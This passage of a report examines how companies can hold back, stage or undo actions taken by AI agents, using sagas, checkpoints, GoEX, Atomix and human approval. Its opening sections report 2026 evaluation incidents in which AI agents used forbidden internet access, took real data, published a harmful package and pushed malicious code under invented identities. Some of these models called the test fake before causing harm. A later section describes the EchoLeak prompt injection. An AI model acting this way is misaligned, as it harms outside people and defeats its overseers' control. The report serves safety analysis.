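An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access as early as late May. In early July the shared service failed under the agents' activity, but the people who repaired and rebuilt it didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. A longer wait before resuming the tests would have helped only if somebody had connected the July failure to what the team noticed in May.

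OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, and it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, the test environment had internet access, although Claude was told in its instructions that it had none. In one incident Claude took several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another it published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

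In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others as serious.

AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that human vigilance narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

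| Incident | Began in 2026 | Tester discovered it | Delay | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Meant to be closed |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | about 3 months | Left open by mistake |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | about 7 months | Left open by mistake |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Open on purpose |

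In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it. The criticism seems fair. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. Its first three incidents came from six runs. Reviewers reading a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of reading any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). AISI's delay was shorter because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and its staff then stopped every run within an hour.

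### New rules for tests

All three testers tightened their controls. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, postponed some training and introduced stricter isolation, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity". AISI is adding monitoring that can stop an action during a run, as well as finer limits on network access. It will also require a reason for each decision to connect a test to the internet.

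Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and resumed them with new rules for its partners. The default is now a sealed environment that connects only to the model, with access keys stored elsewhere. Partners must verify this before each evaluation and monitor the agent while it runs. Anthropic also wants agents to be told "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which was false in these incidents. An agent that finds a working connection has reason to doubt that it has no access, or to doubt that the connection is real, but an instruction not to access the internet applies in either case.

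Another rule is that the task must be solvable. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This suggests that agents are more likely to overstep their limits when they are stuck. Being stuck can't be the full explanation, since AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

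Ordinary companies can accidentally make a task unsolvable when they seal off a test environment. If the refund agent has to confirm that a coat has arrived, but the shop has removed the connection to the warehouse, the agent can't finish the task properly. It may guess or try to get the information some other way.

### Realism and isolation

If the shop restores the warehouse connection, the agent can learn that some parcels wait three days at the loading bay before anyone records them, but it may also be able to change the warehouse's real records. Live data, real customers and outside services reveal errors that an invented environment hides, but each can also let a trial action have real effects. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

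A database branch is one way for developers to get some of the realism of live data with less of the risk. It starts as a copy of the live database and then stores its own changes separately, so it is quick to create and delete. It has the duplicate customers and missing addresses that people seldom think of when they invent test data. But it doesn't receive orders placed after the copy was made, and it won't show what happens when the agent and a clerk edit the same order at once. It also contains real people's details, which would make any leak serious.

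A masked copy replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. This protects customers, but it can remove the evidence the agent needs. Suppose a fraudster has three accounts with the same delivery address. If the masking program gives each account a different address, the agent cannot notice the fraud. The program could give identical addresses the same substitute, but it would probably still give different substitutes to "12a Mill Road" and "Mill Rd 12A", which a careful clerk would recognise as one house.

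Builders of a simulated service, such as a pretend bank, can easily leave out late events. The simulation may accept or refuse payments correctly but omit the possibility that a customer disputes a payment two months later.

A company can also block all outside connections except the few the agent needs. This is much safer than open access, but OpenAI's environment was already supposed to work this way, and the software service was the exception it allowed. Any connection left open needs the same protection as a live system.

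### Agents that recognise a test

Even a completely separate environment can give misleading results if the agent behaves differently in tests. The refund agent might notice that every customer has the same postcode, or that nobody replies to its messages. It might then be more careful because it expects someone to grade it, or less careful because no real money is involved.

Anthropic measured something close to this in September, using a simulated version of the misconfigured security tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning described the situation as fake in some way. In about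 a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, that reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

These results suggest that a model may behave worse when it thinks it is in a test, so a model could look more dangerous in staging than it would be in live use. But the models were right that the situation was fake. Another AI system wrote the supposed humans' messages, which Anthropic admits may have sounded artificial. That system also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test.

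It is also unclear whether the models acted harmfully because they thought the situation was fake, or called it fake to justify what they were going to do anyway. In July Anthropic attributed the real incidents largely to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

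The lower rates for newer models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In October, Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, their good results are weaker evidence of how they would treat a real maintainer.

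A model in live use can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A refund agent with the same tendency might decide that a customer with an odd name and a round-numbered order is made up, and handle her money carelessly.

More realistic tests should reduce both problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily test transcripts can be told apart from real use, and an experiment in which the system running the test received resources from real deployments. A company that tries this with its own agent must check that the resources don't include a live password or a working connection to its customers.

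## Delaying, undoing and compensating for actions

However realistic the tests are, some wrong actions will get past them into live use. A company can delay actions so that there is time to cancel them, or it can undo a wrong action afterwards or compensate for it with another. Engineers knew long before AI agents that a computer can restore its own earlier state more easily than it can reverse its effects on the outside world. This limits undo, which otherwise seems the most attractive option because the agent can work at full speed and the company has to act only when something goes wrong.

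### Output that a computer cannot take back

Many systems regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of their current state, so that they can restart from the latest one after a crash. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out that restarting this way doesn't undo effects outside the system. For example, a printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out.

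Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output after a crash. This is known as the output commit problem. For example, suppose a cash machine's computer saves a checkpoint at 12:00, pays a customer 100 euros at 12:04 and crashes at 12:05. It restarts from its 12:00 state, in which the customer hasn't withdrawn anything, so she has both the cash and her full balance. To prevent this, the computer has to save the withdrawal before it releases the cash. If saving takes two seconds, the customer waits two seconds longer.

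A system can also log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and replay the log after a crash. For an AI agent, the log would have to include the model's answers, because a language model may answer differently the second time.

These methods deal with programs that stop. The survey leaves out programs that keep running and produce wrong results, as the refund agent does when it pays for a coat that nobody returned. The agent could save its state perfectly and still send the payment. To prevent the error by delaying output, the shop would have to wait until it knew the decision was right, which takes up to 20 days rather than two seconds.

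### An email store with an undo function

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store that operators can return to an earlier time without losing the mail that has arrived since. For example, an operator might install a spam filter on Monday, set it up wrongly, and not notice until Wednesday that it is deleting genuine messages. If she restored Monday's backup, she would lose two days of mail.

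With Brown and Patterson's system, she rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake, then repairs the filter. The system then replays every request made to the server since Monday. It delivers each message again, this time through the working filter, and repeats users' actions, such as moving a message to a folder.

The system repeats the requests instead of copying their results, because the results include the damage. A separate program in front of the server records each request before the server processes it, so a faulty server can't corrupt the record.

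Replay can contradict what users have already seen. For example, the repaired filter might remove a message that a user, Anna, has already read. The system keeps a short fingerprint of everything it showed her, so it detects during replay that the message is missing and puts a note in her mailbox to explain why. It ignores changes to anything she hadn't seen, since those changes are the purpose of the repair. If Anna deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes its text, the system doesn't repeat the deletion. It tells her what happened and lets her decide whether to delete the new version.

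The note can't undo what Anna did outside the email store. If the message was a false invoice and she paid it, she still has to get her money back.

Brown and Patterson combined undo with waiting for messages that the server wrongly rejects. The sender immediately receives a notice that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the server within that time, the message arrives. Otherwise, the sender receives a final rejection, and the system then won't deliver the message even in a replay, because the sender may already have done something else, such as phoning the recipient.

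The tests simulated 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. Recording the requests added 62 milliseconds to the shortest delivery sessions and 484 milliseconds to a typical session of reading mail. The log grew by about 4.5 gigabytes a day, so a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks. These figures exclude the effect of a bug that more than doubled the log's size. Rewinding took about ten minutes. The storage system's own restore function took eight seconds, but operators couldn't have reversed a rewind done that way. Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, faster than the 6.7 a second at which they had originally arrived.

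These overheads seem modest for a system that can recover from almost any mistake on the server. Brown and Patterson did not test whether the undo function helped real operators, and explicitly left out unsending email that had gone to other servers.

### Booking a trip as a saga

An agent that works with several companies can't restore their computers to an earlier state. It can instead use a saga, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for a single database, where one long transaction can hold up many short ones. A saga splits the long transaction into a series of short ones that commit separately, each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed.

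*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an engineer's article, applies this to a trip for which a program books a car, a flight and a hotel. If the hotel is full, the program cancels the flight and then the car. With T for a step and C for its compensation, the sequence is

T₁ (car), T₂ (flight), T₃ (hotel) fails, C₂ (cancel flight), C₁ (cancel car).

If the car company allows free cancellation, C₁ restores the earlier situation, at least for the traveller. C₂ may repair only part of the harm. For example, the airline might keep 60 euros of a 300-euro fare.

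Undoing an action gets harder when other people have acted in the meantime. Suppose an agent books a seat on a flight with five free seats, and then another customer books one, leaving three. Cancelling the agent's booking should add one seat to the current count, making four. If the cancellation restored the original count of five, the airline would sell one seat twice. Adjusting the current state avoids this mistake, but it can't compensate everyone affected. If the agent held the last seat for ten minutes, someone else may have seen a full flight and bought a train ticket instead.

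A saga also works only if the system detects that something has failed. If the agent books the hotel for the wrong month, all three steps succeed and no compensation runs.

### GoEX: act first, check afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEX, software that can undo actions proposed by a language model. People had usually checked a model's proposed action before a program carried it out, which is difficult if the action is a piece of code. Patil and colleagues thought it would often be easier to check the result afterwards and undo the action if necessary. GoEX supports this for files, databases and online services.

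GoEX offers two kinds of undo for a database. With versioning, the database doesn't complete the change until the user accepts it, so it can reliably return to the earlier state, but other users may have to wait. With reversal, the change takes effect immediately and nobody has to wait, but the language model writes a second command to undo the change and may get it wrong. GoEX therefore tries both commands on a tiny made-up database and shows the user the outcome. This tests whether the second command reverses the first, but the user still has to judge whether the first was a good idea.

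For online services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If the table has no reversal for an action, the language model proposes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who can't accept even one failure can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by giving the agent only the passwords it needs. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent gets access to Slack but not to the bank. GoEX selects the passwords by searching the request for the service's name. This method is crude, because a request to email a customer about her bank's complaint might also give the agent access to the bank.

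The paper is evidence that engineers could build such a system in 2024, but it reports no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the system's undo worked.

### Newer systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works and notes that reversing effects outside the agent is even rarer.

Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, handles reversible and irreversible actions differently. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the reservations at once, because it can cancel them. It holds back the confirmation email and notifies the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email. With GoEX, which does not delay the email, the only options would be to accept the risk of a wrong one or forbid the agent to send any.

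The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer service for an online shop and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or half-finished changes. In a separate test, they created 500 situations in which the system should have cancelled an email.

| Method | Clean successes in 30 tasks | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
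| Atomix | 17 | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 16 | 200 |
| Compensate, as in a saga | 2 | 400 |
| Reserve first, confirm later | 1 | 0 |
| No protection | 0 | 500 |

Atomix was no better than checkpoints at completing tasks, since a difference of one task in 30 is too small to be meaningful. Its advantage was that it also held back every wrong email and sent all 500 emails it should have sent. Even without injected faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix, so 17 of 30 is probably close to the most any recovery method could achieve with that model.

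Atomix required only about 17 lines of code per tool and added microseconds to each call. But engineers have to tell it which actions are irreversible. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email action, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out.

These faults were mostly easy for software to detect because the tool reported an error or timed out. The harder ones were calls that succeeded even though the agent received an error. A refund agent might then pay the customer again. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines recorded runs for the extra external effects of recovering from such half-finished tasks. Atomix can detect the repeated payment, but it doesn't check whether the first one was correct. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that to a separate check, which a company can add before the commit.

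Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, checks the whole task before releasing its effects. In one of their examples, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Its median rollback took about four milliseconds. Tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, not counting time spent waiting for human approval, which may well be the longest delay in practice.

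All 45 tasks broke a rule that Cordon could check. A refund for a missing coat breaks no such rule if the order is real and the amount is correct, so Cordon would probably release it. Rollback is fast because the effects haven't left the system yet. After Cordon sends a message, it can only keep the records someone would need to compensate for the message.

Other systems differ in who chooses the compensation. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that it can compensate for the step even much later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and the details that action needs. For example, if an agent tried a payment three times before it worked, the model has to find the successful attempt and refund only that one. Engineers can avoid the risk that the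 model gets this wrong by writing the compensation for each tool in advance, as they do for Atomix.

### Whether undo can replace waiting

A good argument for relying on undo is that the refund shop would have to deal only with the wrong refunds, which number about ten. If it holds every payment overnight instead, it delays hundreds of correct refunds to give its staff a chance to catch those ten.

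But someone has to notice an error before it can be undone. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both an agent's context (the text the model works from) and its working environment, then lets the agent try again with notes from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that this system relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery. That may work when a program fails to run, but an agent that wrongly believes a coat has arrived has no reason to rewind. The agent can also be wrong about whether undo is possible, as Replit's agent was after it deleted Lemkin's database.

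Automatic measurements help only with errors they can detect. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS system keeps a list of the actions its agents take and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse them. For the refund agent, such a measure would have to get worse when the agent paid for a missing coat, but nothing in the shop's accounts gets worse for 20 days.

Errors discovered late are more expensive to undo because there are more of them and each is harder to undo. Suppose a shop's agent issues ten 50-euro refunds a day by mistake. If the shop discovers the problem after one day, it has ten refunds to reclaim, and perhaps nine customers in ten pay the money back, so it loses 50 euros. After 20 days, it has 200 refunds to reclaim, and perhaps only three customers in four pay, because some cards have expired and some people have spent the money. The shop then loses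 2,500 euros, which is 50 times as much for a delay 20 times as long.

The refunds are separate from one another. But people and programs build further work on the results of many other mistakes, a danger that Patil and colleagues also mention. For example, an agent might merge the records of two customers named Maria Santos. An hour later, an employee can separate them in a minute. After three weeks, the merged record may contain eight new orders, a changed address and a complaint, and the employee has to work out which customer each belongs to. A delivery company may already have sent one customer's medicine to the other.

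The damage can grow much faster than the delay. If each affected record leads to an average of r new ones a day, then after d days there are

(1 + r)^d

affected records. With r = 0.1, one wrong record becomes about seven in 20 days. With r = 0.3, it becomes about 190. Real growth would be less regular and would usually slow down eventually, but the formula shows why it matters so much whether other work depends on the mistake.

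Elnozahy and colleagues describe a similar problem among computers. If one computer rolls back to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the computer that received the message has to roll back too, and so do any others that the recipient has since sent messages to. In the worst case, this "domino effect" returns every computer to its initial state. Engineers can prevent it by coordinating the checkpoints, but a company can't coordinate checkpoints with its customers.

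Replaying the good work also takes longer the later an error is caught. At the speed Brown and Patterson measured, their email store would need about 15 days to replay 20 days of peak traffic. During that time users could read their mail but not reorganise it, and new messages would have to wait. The real figure would be lower, because ordinary traffic is lighter and Brown and Patterson thought they could make replay much faster.

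Undo therefore works well in place of waiting when errors show quickly and little depends on the result, as when an agent edits a file and a programmer tests it the same afternoon, but it is a poor substitute with errors like the refund agent's. Even the systems built around undo delay actions they can't reverse, such as the email store's final rejections and the emails Atomix sends.

A company that relies on undo also has to prepare for it when the agent acts. According to the survey on lasting memory, software has to record how to reverse an action at that point, or the record won't be available later. The company must then keep its records for longer than errors take to show, and keep a copy from before the fault, which Azure Front Door's automatic recovery lacked. Brown and Patterson's log covers three weeks, so if an error took 20 days to surface, the operator would have about a day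 to start the undo before the first of the requests she needed was deleted from the disk.

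## Which agent tasks can be held back and which take effect at once

To decide between holding an action back and undoing it later, a company needs to know how long it can still stop or reverse the action and how soon someone will notice a mistake. Both times vary widely between tasks. The cases in earlier sections give some idea of what happens when a mistake takes longer to show than the company was prepared to wait.

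### Eight cases compared

| Case | What the developers staged | What they held back | Length of the watch | Time for the error to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Service Control, 2025 | A version | The update in later regions | Typically about a week | 14 days | Missed, worldwide crashes |
| Azure's network agent | A version | The update on most machines | Up to 30 days | 1 to 3 days | Caught in Canary |
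| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | A version of customers' settings | The settings at later sites | 5 to 10 minutes in all | Probably minutes | Missed, worldwide outage |
| Tesla's cut-in predictions | A version | Control of the car | A few seconds per prediction | A few seconds | Caught automatically |
| Toronto's kidney model | A version | Predictions, from doctors | About five months | A day or two for the image fault | Caught before use |
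| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | A version | Public release, during staff use | Not published | An idle hour or more | Missed, live for 15 days |
| GitHub's staged mode | Single actions | Labels, comments and closures | No set length | Perhaps weeks for a wrong closure | No published results |
| Replit's shared database | Nothing | Nothing | None | Nine days | Live data deleted, then recovered |

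In the three successful cases, developers were still monitoring when the error appeared, and their measurements revealed it. Front Door and Service Control both failed after monitoring had ended, although longer monitoring alone would not have helped with Service Control.

Claude Code fits the pattern less well. Anthropic's staff probably used the new version long enough to run into the bug, but an unrelated change hid it in most of their sessions. Replit's case doesn't fit either, because the developer mistakenly believed he was working on something separate from the live app. The same is true of most of the 2026 security evaluations.

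Only GitHub's method holds back individual actions, so these cases provide much better evidence about staging versions than about staging actions. They also aren't a fair sample of releases, because companies write about their successes and worst outages but seldom about ordinary releases.

### Two questions about any task

Waiting will help with a task only if the company can hold or reverse the task's effect at acceptable cost, and if an error will show while the company can still do so.

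The harm caused by waiting matters because a company can technically delay almost any action. It could make a robot arm wait a day before each movement, but the arm would then be useless. Reversal has a similar practical limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation would be prohibitively expensive.

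An action can also become irreversible over time. *POLAR* describes a system that scores each possible reversal between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a weight for each label, an exact reversal scores 1, and a compensation that loses a fifth of the value scores 0.8. A reversal that depends on a condition keeps its score while the condition holds, then drops to 0. For example, if a hotel allows free cancellation until Friday evening, an agent that is unsure about a booking can safely make it on Thursday, but not on Saturday.

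*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup satisfies only the first requirement. If an agent publishes a price list by mistake and deletes it an hour later, the website is back to normal, but a competitor may have saved the list.

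The two questions give four combinations.

Suppose an agent changes the prices of 2,000 products on a database branch. The next morning, an employee reviewing the changes finds a 400-euro coat priced at 4 euros. Waiting works well here, and the company needs little else, because it could hold back the new prices and the error showed up before they took effect.

Holding back an agent's output doesn't help if the error stays hidden during the delay. Suppose an agent prepares a sales analysis and counts returned goods as sold. The company can hold the report for a month without harming anyone, but the wrong total will look as plausible then as it did on the first day. The company discovers the error half a year later, when a new warehouse planned from those figures stands half empty.

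A small canary is more useful than a hold when an agent posts opening times on a public page. The company can't make customers forget a wrong time they have already read, but the first to find the door locked will probably complain within minutes. The company can then correct the post and stop the agent before it makes the same mistake for 50 other branches.

The worst case is an action that nobody can reverse and whose harm takes months to show. If an agent sends a customer's medical letter to an outside translation service that keeps copies, the company may find out only when the service has a data leak. Waiting and monitoring don't protect the customer here, so the company has to block the agent from sending such letters or check each one before it goes out.

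### Time limits for common tasks

Outside services often determine how long an action can be delayed or undone. Gmail lets a user cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after pressing send. In ACH, an American bank-transfer system, the sender generally has five banking days after settlement to request a reversal, and only for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. If the recipient has already spent the money, his bank may be unable to return it. Payments over FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, are final once they go through. The sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient doesn't have to agree.

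An American share trade binds both sides as soon as it executes, so the usual one-business-day wait for settlement does not hold the trade back. An exchange may cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price, but usually only if someone requests a review within 30 minutes. GitHub can restore many deleted repositories within 90 days of deletion.

| Task | Time in which the company can stop or reverse it | An error that shows early | An error that shows late |
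|---|---|---|---|
| Code change awaiting merge | Until someone merges it | A test fails | A rare fault loses data months later |
| Database edit on a branch | Until someone applies it to the live data | A price is absurd | A wrong tax code surfaces in the annual accounts |
| E-mail with delayed sending | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | Wrong recipient | A promise the company can't keep |
| Refund | As long as the shop delays payment | More than the order cost | The coat never arrives |
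| ACH bank transfer | Five banking days after settlement, for some errors | The same invoice paid twice | A forged invoice |
| Instant payment | Only before sending | The intended recipient reports no money | A forged invoice |
| Share trade | Before execution, or about 30 minutes to request a review of an obviously wrong price | An extra zero in the order | A poor investment |
| Public post | Only before posting | A wrong opening time | A false claim that other sites have copied |
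| Deletion of a GitHub repository | 90 days in many cases | Another program fails the next day | An auditor asks for the code a year later |
| Query that reveals private data | Only before sending | Usually none | The data turns up in a leak |
| Command to a machine | Only before it moves | A collision | Slight overheating that ruins the motor |

Most tasks fit more than one combination, because the answer to the second question depends on the error. A 30-second delay before an e-mail is sent gives a user time to stop it if she realises at once that she chose the wrong Anna from her address book, but it doesn't help when an agent offers a customer a discount the company abolished last year. A company deciding whether to automate its e-mails therefore has to name the mistakes it is worried about.

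A long time limit for undoing an action doesn't help much if nobody notices the error before it expires. The 90 days for restoring a deleted repository are much longer than Gmail's 30 seconds for unsending an email, but a company that uses the code only for its annual audit could easily notice the deletion too late.

### Finding the step that commits

A single task often contains several of these actions. For example, an agent that handles suppliers' invoices might read an e-mail, look up the contract, update a record on a database branch, draft a reply and pay by instant transfer. If the company held every step overnight, each invoice would take five nights. If it held only the payment and the reply, the agent could prepare everything in a few minutes, and the company would still have a night to stop the two steps it can't undo.

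*Revisable by Design* defines a reversibility ratio for a task. The ratio depends on the tools available to the agent, so it is known before the task starts. It is useful as a first check, but a company shouldn't use it to decide which actions to hold back, because an agent with nineteen harmless tools and one payment tool can still empty the company's bank account.

You can't always tell from a tool's name whether it makes a permanent change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent close a browser tab that contained an unsaved draft, then restored the tab. Chromium (Chrome's open-source relative) and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered it from an editor with formatting, the kind many websites use for posts. So closing a tab can permanently delete a draft, depending on the website and the browser.

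The agent may also not know that its action has taken effect. If a bank carries out a transfer but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the money again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated services and two small language models. With simple retrying, the agents repeated a completed action in 35% of wire transfer trials, 60% of subscription renewal trials and 53% of trials across all twelve tasks.

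The usual remedy is to attach an identifier to the request, so that the bank recognises the second attempt as the same payment. This eliminated duplicates in both payment tasks, but only three of the twelve services supported such identifiers, and overall duplicates fell only to 45%. Sah and colleagues mainly used models far weaker than current ones. A better model still wouldn't receive a lost confirmation, and could only check the account before trying again, if the bank allows that.

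A hold has to cover every attempt, including retries. If an employee approves a payment of 500 euros and the software lets the agent retry freely, the agent may make the payment twice and send 1,000 euros.

### When reading has an effect

An agent that reads from an outside service also sends information to that service, so holding back only its writes still lets data out. If it searches the web for "Maria Santos kidney surgery Lisbon", the search company receives her name and her illness, and the agent's log records only a search.

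An agent can also take in an attacker's instructions when it reads. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's e-mail and documents. A crafted e-mail could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability. Holding back payments or deletions would not have stopped the attack, because it needed neither.

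One possible defence is to judge a read by what the agent did before it. Waghmare and Sufi's software lets an agent read files freely, but after that it treats any connection to an unapproved outside address as irreversible and asks a person before allowing it. They applied this rule to old recordings of agents that attackers had tricked. It would have caught the action that served the attacker in all 29 runs where they could identify one, while asking only before writes would have caught 18.

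All 11 additional catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In runs without an attack, the rule added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule would have made. However, the recordings come from a single older model, and nobody knows how the runs would have continued after a refusal.

### When the error shows long after the hold

The wrong sales total belongs to the combination where companies are most likely to mislead themselves. Holding the report for a week feels careful, and nothing bad happens, but nobody is using the report, so the error can't come to light. A subtle flaw in code also stays hidden while the change waits to be merged.

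Holding back an agent's output helps only if someone checks it during the delay. For the sales report, an analyst could recalculate the total from the bank deposits without looking at the agent's method. If she only reads the report, she will probably accept the same plausible figure as everyone else.

She can do this for a random sample of reports, but not for all of them. Suppose the agent writes 200 reports a month and 5% contain a serious mistake. By the same arithmetic as for the refunds, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one serious mistake if she recalculates 20 reports, and about a 95% chance if she recalculates 60.

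Lonkar's test of new agent versions on fresh cases is also an active check. It can reveal a decline before any customer is affected, as long as whoever scores the results can recognise a bad result.

The check has to test for the right error. At its 2026 conference, the monitoring company Datadog demonstrated an agent that finds a slow database query and rewrites it. According to TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026), the agent then measures the new query's speed on a copy of the database's structure and proposes the change for human review. This is a good active check for speed. But if the rewritten query were faster because it left out customers without a postal address, it would still pass the speed test, and the company might notice only when those customers stopped receiving invoices. TechTarget notes that nobody outside Datadog has data yet on the quality of the fixes.

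If no check can reveal an error in advance, the company can limit how many changes the agent makes. Suppose a flaw in merged code takes six weeks to surface. An agent that merges 200 changes a week will by then have added 1,200 that engineers may have to search, and other work will depend on many of them. At 20 a week, there would be only 120. The limit doesn't reveal the flaw any sooner, and the company loses much of the speed it wanted from the agent. That may be worthwhile for code that handles payments, but not for code that draws the company's logo.

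### Asking a person to approve

Human approval holds an action until someone has reviewed it. This can prevent an irreversible effect, which a canary release can't do. But reviewers can catch only the errors they can see at that moment. A clerk who approves a refund for a coat can't see that the coat will never arrive. Asking a second clerk wouldn't help, but showing both of them the warehouse's records might.

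Reviewers also get tired. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings of ordinary work, their rule would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, or for roughly one action in five. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have needed no approval. An employee who oversees a hundred such runs a day would receive about 160 requests, nearly all harmless, and would probably start approving them without much thought.

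Users of Claude Code seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn here is one stretch of work between a user's messages.)

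Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is consistent with that, though it could also mean that these users give the agent harder work. Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval for every action, since these would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It also sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer approvals.

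Interrupting an agent works well in programming because most of its edits stay on the programmer's computer, where she can discard them. It doesn't work for an instant payment, because the money has gone by the time anyone reacts. The sensible compromise is to let the agent work freely until the step that makes an action final, and to require approval there, with the evidence the reviewer needs shown on the same screen. The reviewer then gets only a few requests, for the decisions that matter.

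### What waiting costs

A hold delays the correct actions too. Suppose a share p of the actions is wrong, a check during the hold reveals a share q of those, and each one it stops saves an amount L. Then holding an action is worthwhile if the delay costs less than

p × q × L.

If the shop's agent pays 500 refunds a day and ten are wrong, p is 2%. Suppose a wrong refund costs 50 euros and an overnight check finds 30% of the wrong ones, so q is 0.3. The hold then saves 0.02 × 0.3 × 50 = 0.30 euros per refund. If answering customers' messages about the delay costs more than that per refund, the shop should pay at once. If the check finds nothing, q is zero and the hold saves nothing, however expensive the mistakes are.

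Delay can also cause the harm that the hold was meant to prevent. If an agent fixes a security flaw and the company holds the fix for two weeks, attackers have two more weeks to exploit the flaw. An emergency stop for a machine should never wait for approval. Share prices move while an order waits, so a trade that a manager approves after lunch won't have quite the same terms as the one the agent proposed that morning.

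Code that is held back also gets stale, because other programmers keep changing the same files. After a month, the agent's change may no longer fit the current code. Somebody then has to adapt it, which can introduce a new error that the original tests don't cover.

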